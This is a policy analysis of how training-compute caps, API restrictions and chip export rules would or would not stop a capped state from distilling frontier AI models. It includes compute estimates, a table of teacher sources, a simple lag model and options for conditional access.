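Counting only the new run is the easiest rule to enforce. An inspector can calculate the compute from the model's size, the number of tokens and the number of passes, then check it against the chips' logs. Chip-hours alone aren't enough, because they don't show how fast the chips ran. DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours on R1-Zero, which at full speed would have been $3.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, several times what the run can actually have used. The rule catches very large fine-tuning and RL runs but misses almost all ordinary distillation. If a developer starts from a strong open-weight model, that model's pre-training isn't counted.

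Counting the compute the teacher uses to generate answers makes little difference to small runs, but it would push the large case over MIRI's post-training limit. To count it, an inspector would have to know the teacher's active parameters and how many answers the developer discarded. Both are easy to find if the developer runs an open-weight teacher in a monitored data centre. If the teacher is behind an API, only the provider knows its size, and generating the answers leaves no trace on the developer's own chips. Generation would also look like permitted use, because the draft treaty's chip monitoring is mainly meant to distinguish running existing models from training new ones.

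Counting the base model's training toward a cap would cover developers that build on someone else's large run or split their own into stages. Under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP, a developer could give a new 32-billion-parameter base model only about 5 trillion tokens of pre-training, a third of what Llama 3 was trained on. The rule would also stop a hospital from fine-tuning an existing model of that size on its own records, because the model's original training would already have used up the whole allowance. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem with a separate post-training limit, but this lets a developer keep the benefit of an old base model.

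To apply the rule, an inspector would have to establish which base model the developer used and how much computation went into it. If the developer falsely claimed to have started from scratch, the inspector could often detect this by comparing the student's weights with those of known open models, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. The amount of computation would be harder to establish if the base model's original developer had never published the figures.

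Counting the teacher's training compute toward the student's total is the only one of these rules that reflects where the distilled skill came from. But it is hard to say how much of that compute to count. Counting all of it would put every student of GPT-5 above $10^{24}$ FLOP, even one trained on a hundred of its answers. The rule could also apply to almost any new model, since the web is full of AI-written text.

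Dividing the teacher's training compute among buyers in proportion to the tokens they bought would instead count too little. Suppose GPT-5 writes a quadrillion tokens over its lifetime. A developer that bought 4.3 billion of them would be assigned about $3\times10^{20}$ FLOP, less than the compute needed to train the student on them once. The share is small because ordinary customers, who train no models, account for nearly all the use.

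A regulator could instead set a lower limit for runs that use a stronger model's answers. If distillation cut the computation needed by a factor of five, for example, the limit would be a fifth of the normal one. This targets the advantage the developer gains, but that advantage varies so much between subjects that any single factor would be wrong for many models.

Counting any of the teacher model's compute toward the cap requires evidence of where the training text came from. An inspector would need the dataset, records of how the developer made or bought it, and preferably the provider's logs of the requests that produced it. A developer that wanted to hide the source could have another model rewrite the answers, or buy them from a reseller that kept no records. Watermark tests aren't yet reliable enough to prove the source in such cases.

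Testing finished models avoids some of these problems, because a tester doesn't need to know where a model's abilities came from. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body may evaluate models from declared training runs and use the results to revise the thresholds. If students below the cap turned out to be unexpectedly capable, the body could lower the cap. But a developer doesn't have to declare a run below $10^{22}$ FLOP, so a student like DeepSeek's might go untested.

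## Whether restricting access would stop a capped state

A training cap set near frontier scale would miss nearly all distillation runs, so a government that wanted to stop a capped state from distilling would have to block its access to teacher models. A state that already has a good open-weight base model can get training examples from at least five sources, and a rule about who may directly use an API covers only one of them.

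### Where a state can find a teacher

| Source | Would an API rule cover it? | What limits its usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, through an API | Yes, though resellers get around it | Hidden reasoning, bans, price |
| Open-weight models already downloaded | No | They trail the frontier, and running them takes chips |
| Datasets already collected | No | The models that wrote them get older |
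| Models from countries outside the restrictions | Only if those countries adopt the rule too | Few such countries have strong models |
| The state's own earlier models | No | Improving them takes chips |

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot published the post-trained version of its model, so anyone with the files can use it as a teacher without first post-training a base model. That model was also the best of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues compared.

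Governments could try to restrict future releases, but the United States has been moving the other way. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created an export control on certain AI model weights as part of a wider rule, and four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule. The November rule on overseas data centres formally removed the control, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

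Collected datasets are just as hard to take back. Lambert estimates that three Chinese companies had gathered 150 to 400 billion tokens from Claude by February 2026. A developer can reuse this data whenever it gets a better base model, and DeepSeek's V3-Base scored higher than any of the smaller students after training on the same examples. But the quality of the data is limited by the model that generated it, so the data becomes less useful as closed models improve.

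An American rule also has limited force abroad. The emergency order that CNAS recommends would bind only Americans and people on American territory. CNAS expects the proposed Remote Access Security Act to cover remote use of American-controlled hardware anywhere, which might include a foreign company's model if it runs on American chips. If China were capped, it would have few strong foreign models to use outside the United States, but any other capped state could use China's models, which include the best open-weight ones.

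Finally, a state's developers can use their own models to train new ones, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1 on examples from R1-Zero. CNAS notes that developers can also feed skills gained in post-training into the next model's pre-training, so each generation starts from a stronger base. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a shift from imitation towards models that learn by interacting with an environment and can acquire skills their training data didn't contain. These methods need no outside teacher, but they probably use more of the state's own chips than learning from the other sources does.

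### Second-hand distillation

A state may benefit from a closed model even if its own developers have never queried it. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has distilled an American model's skills into an open-weight model, others can freely distil from that open-weight model.

The clearest documented case of a company learning from someone else's open-weight models is American. In *Inkling*, Thinking Machines describes a model with 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, that it pre-trained from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. The company began post-training with SFT on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. This stage used a small fraction of the compute, and most went to RL, in which the model made more than 30 million attempts at tasks.

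The company's own comparison includes both Kimi K2.5 and a closed frontier model. Scores are percentages:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Inkling | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 95.8 | 97.1 | 99.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 87.9 | 87.2 | 92.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.4 | 29.7 | 53.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.8 | 77.6 | 95.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.3 | 63.8 | 84.6 |

Inkling scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 on four of these tests and much higher on Terminal-Bench, although the agent tests used different software for different models. Much of that lead probably came from RL, since Thinking Machines reports that reasoning scores rose throughout the RL stage.

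If the US agencies are right that Moonshot trained its Kimi models on the outputs of American models, some of what Inkling learned may have come from GPT or Claude models, but only the link from Kimi to Inkling is documented. Nobody has measured how much of a closed model's skill remains after two rounds of distillation, and it can't be inferred from Inkling's results because they also reflect so much RL. The second round took under six months, from the Kimi K2.5 paper in February 2026 to Inkling's release in July.

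A capped state couldn't repeat Inkling's pre-training, which by the usual formula took about $1.1\times10^{25}$ FLOP, eleven times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. But it wouldn't need to, because Thinking Machines published Inkling's weights. In November, Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a successor with 594 billion parameters and a plan to release its weights the following week under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. Restrictions on Chinese customers of American APIs don't prevent anyone from downloading such a model.

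### If open models keep pace without closed teachers

How much closing the API would set back a capped state depends largely on how well open-weight developers would do without closed models to learn from. If they would progress just as fast, the state's best teacher would change from the newest closed model to the newest open-weight model, which is three or four months behind on general indexes and six or seven months behind in cybersecurity. The state would lose that many months once, and the gap wouldn't grow.

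A capped state that lost access to closed frontier models might be set back less than expected, because the strongest model often isn't the best teacher and open-weight models provide the full reasoning traces and probabilities that closed ones withhold. A state with a large base model might lose more, since a stronger student can make better use of a frontier teacher.

Several analysts who oppose unauthorised distillation still expect something close to this. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. Chan attributed China's small lag to efficient engineering, smuggled chips, overseas computing power, distillation and other factors. Fedasiuk credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and says Moonshot itself developed its method of coordinating many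 agents.

Inkling is also consistent with this view, because imitation took up so little of its training. Imitation still matters, since RL can achieve very little on a small model without it. But Thinking Machines got its starting data from open-weight models, and a capped state could do the same.

### If open models depended on closed teachers

Now suppose that open-weight developers had relied heavily on closed models and progress more slowly without them. If the lag at closure is $G_0$ months and open models then advance at a fraction $r$ of the frontier's pace, the lag after $t$ months is

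$$G(t) = G_0 + (1-r)\,t$$

With a starting lag of four months, this gives:

| Open models' pace after closure | Lag after one year | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the frontier's | 4 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 5.2 months | 6.4 months |
| 75% | 7 months | 10 months |
| 50% | 10 months | 16 months |

A capped state that learns from open models would fall behind along with them. Restricting access would then be worth much more than the initial lag suggests, and its value would grow over time.

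The delay to Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is the best evidence for this case, though only one anonymous source blamed it partly on safeguards against distillation. According to Fedasiuk, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding watermarks of American models on many Chinese ones. If that is correct, Chinese developers trained on text from American models, but they could have gotten it from the open web, and the watermarks don't show how much it helped.

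The lag would grow only if every leading open-weight developer slowed down, because the state can switch to whichever one publishes the best model. Interconnected predicts that closure would hurt independent companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI more than larger ones such as Alibaba, Xiaomi and ByteDance. The lag would stay roughly the same if just one of the larger companies, or an American company, kept pace with the frontier and published its weights.

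The effect of restrictions also depends on which state they target. If it is China, a single set of restrictions affects both the capped state and most of the leading open-weight developers. If it is another country, restricting its access would not stop Moonshot from learning from closed models and publishing the result. To close this second-hand route, providers would have to keep their models' answers from open-weight developers everywhere.

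China's lag would most likely grow for a while and then level off. Losing a convenient source of data would slow some companies, but they could replace it by paying experts, running more RL or using each other's models. The sources on Z.AI's delay don't suggest the company has given up on GLM-5.5.

### Access as a reward for accepting a cap

A state might want something in return for accepting a training cap, and access to frontier models is an obvious offer. The state's hospitals, companies and ministries would get many of the benefits of frontier AI without the state having to train any. MIRI's draft treaty uses the same incentive in reverse by letting members bar non-member countries from AI APIs.

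But legitimate customers can train on a model's answers too, so giving the state access as a reward would also let it distill the model without false accounts or resellers. Withdrawing access would be a weak punishment, because the state would keep the answers it had already collected. It could use the service for a year, leave the agreement and then train on those answers.

A national quota wouldn't help much. If 100 million people each received 5,000 tokens a day, the country would receive 500 billion tokens a day, more than a hundred times the size of DeepSeek's R1 dataset. A quota small enough to prevent distillation would make access nearly worthless as a reward. Limits on individual accounts are more promising. If each account were limited to a million tokens a month, a developer would need about 4,300 accounts to collect an R1-sized dataset in a month. But that is far fewer than the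 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's first report, and a government that wanted to cheat could issue the identity documents itself.

Answer-only access would hide the model's reasoning traces from the state's developers, but they could still collect code, tool commands and final answers, or ask the model to grade their own student model's work. In tests by Hong and colleagues, a small student model improved greatly from text-only grading. To block these uses too, the provider would have to refuse many ordinary requests from programmers and analysts.

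Under supervised hosting, the model would run in a data centre that the provider or international inspectors controlled, and registered organisations would connect to it. The inspectors could see who was asking, what they asked and how their requests changed over time. No single company can see all of this today when a campaign uses several routes. The inspectors could also restrict some customers to approved applications, such as a hospital records system, that don't allow bulk copying of answers.

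American chip rules offer partial precedents for conditional access. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the January 2025 rule's two kinds of approval for data-centre companies. Companies from the United States and certain allies could build almost anywhere under a single authorisation, while others could build only in specified places.

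A year later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing some chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also requires the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the exporter to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

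These conditions cover who uses the chips. Supervised hosting would also have to control what customers did with the model's output, which is much harder once the text has left the data centre. The state would have to let foreigners see its questions. It would probably refuse for military and intelligence work, so the agencies doing that work would still want their own model.

Under an audited pledge, the state would promise not to train on the answers, and inspectors would check its datasets and chip records, much as MIRI's draft proposes for large runs. Ordinary users could then have the full service, including the reasoning. But distillation runs can be so small that inspectors could easily miss them. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the R1 data takes 16 H100 chips less than a week. A trillion-parameter student would be harder to hide, because just holding it in memory during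 training takes many more chips.

The most workable arrangement might combine audits and supervised hosting with access to older models only. If the provider offered only models no better than the best open-weight ones, the state's developers would learn little from them that they couldn't learn from models they can download. The state would still benefit, because the provider would supply the chips to run the models. This would be a smaller reward than frontier access, but the state would gain much less by cheating.

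Interconnected suggests that tolerating some distillation could help keep a rival behind, since a student that only copies can't surpass its teacher. A state with easy access to examples would also have less reason to develop its own. But the blog acknowledges that capable engineers eventually do better than the model they copied, and Inkling's results on Terminal-Bench are consistent with this. Tolerating distillation would be risky if the state has the chips to run RL.

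### How chip limits interact with access limits

The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres is one chip limit that affects distillation indirectly. BIS (2026) presented it as a way to bring remote access to advanced chips into line with the controls on shipping them. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

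Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), counted across data centres that are linked to share work. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to these companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on.

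TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, the threshold comes to $7.5\times10^{17}$ operations per second, or about 760 H100 chips. The January 2025 rule was more generous in one respect, because it let a single buyer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year on the grounds that this amount was low and posed no significant security risk (Faegre Drinker, 2025).

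These are the times a company would need for various training runs if it rented exactly the threshold amount and the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed:

| Training run | FLOP | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-billion-parameter student, three passes through the R1 data | $2.5\times10^{21}$ | 2 hours |
| The same student, one pass through 400 billion tokens | $7.7\times10^{22}$ | 3 days |
| Pre-training that student's base model | $3.0\times10^{24}$ | 4 months |
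| Kimi K2.5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $5.8\times10^{24}$ | 7 months |
| Pre-training Inkling | $1.1\times10^{25}$ | 14 months |
| GPT-5 (Epoch AI's estimate) | $6.6\times10^{25}$ | 7 years |

A company could therefore do as much SFT as it wanted without reaching the threshold. The rule mainly restricts the pre-training that produces a good student and the large-scale RL that can make it better than its teacher. CNAS makes a similar argument for keeping chip controls alongside access limits, since a developer needs computing power to train better models on distilled outputs and to run those models for many users.

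Chips also affect how easily a developer can replace a closed teacher. DeepSeek used about 5,000 chip-hours to generate its fine-tuning data. At that rate, generating 400 billion tokens would take 465,000 chip-hours, or 26 days on 760 H100s. So a developer with those chips and a good open-weight model could replace a very large volume of purchased answers in about a month, though it would probably need longer if it discarded many of the answers it generated. The new answers might not be as good as the purchased ones, and the chips wouldn't be available for RL meanwhile.

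Limits on chips and limits on access to closed models make each other more effective, because a state without access needs more chips to make its own training data, and one short of chips gains more from answers generated on someone else's machines. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to double if it loses overseas computing power entirely. If each release brought the same improvement as before, this would halve Moonshot's pace. If other open-weight developers slowed as much, a four-month lag would grow to ten months within a year, even if every API stayed open.

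The effect may not last. Chan notes that Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, while Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Chan expects individual Chinese chips to remain slower than the best American ones, but thinks export controls may speed up China's chip industry in the long run. A cap set by an agreement wouldn't loosen this way, as long as the state kept to it.

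### When access limits would suffice, delay or fail

Whether restricting access would work depends partly on the purpose of the cap. If the cap is only meant to keep a state a few months behind the frontier, closing the API would be enough, provided the restrictions also stopped most resellers. The best remaining model to distill from would then be an open-weight model that was already a few months behind.

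Access limits would be enough to keep the state below a fixed level of capability only under much stricter conditions. They would work only if no developer anywhere published a model above that level, the state didn't already have a large collection of answers from one, and it lacked the chips to reach the level through its own RL. These conditions are most plausible for a new and dangerous skill that only one or two closed models have, if their providers restrict access from the start.

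If other developers keep publishing better models, access limits only delay the capped state. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it off general sale, but an open-weight model had apparently passed it by November. A seven-month delay is long enough to fix many of the software flaws that such a model can find, but it would be of little use to a government that wanted to keep the capability from a rival permanently. Chip limits or a real slowdown among all the leading open-weight developers could lengthen the delay.

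Access limits fail once a model above the forbidden level is free to download, because the state can then use it as a teacher even if APIs are closed. They can fail earlier if resellers keep supplying answers in bulk, or if the agreement itself gives the state frontier access without audits. A state that already has a strong base model and enough chips for large-scale RL could also exceed the forbidden level without a foreign teacher, and only a limit on its own training would stop it.
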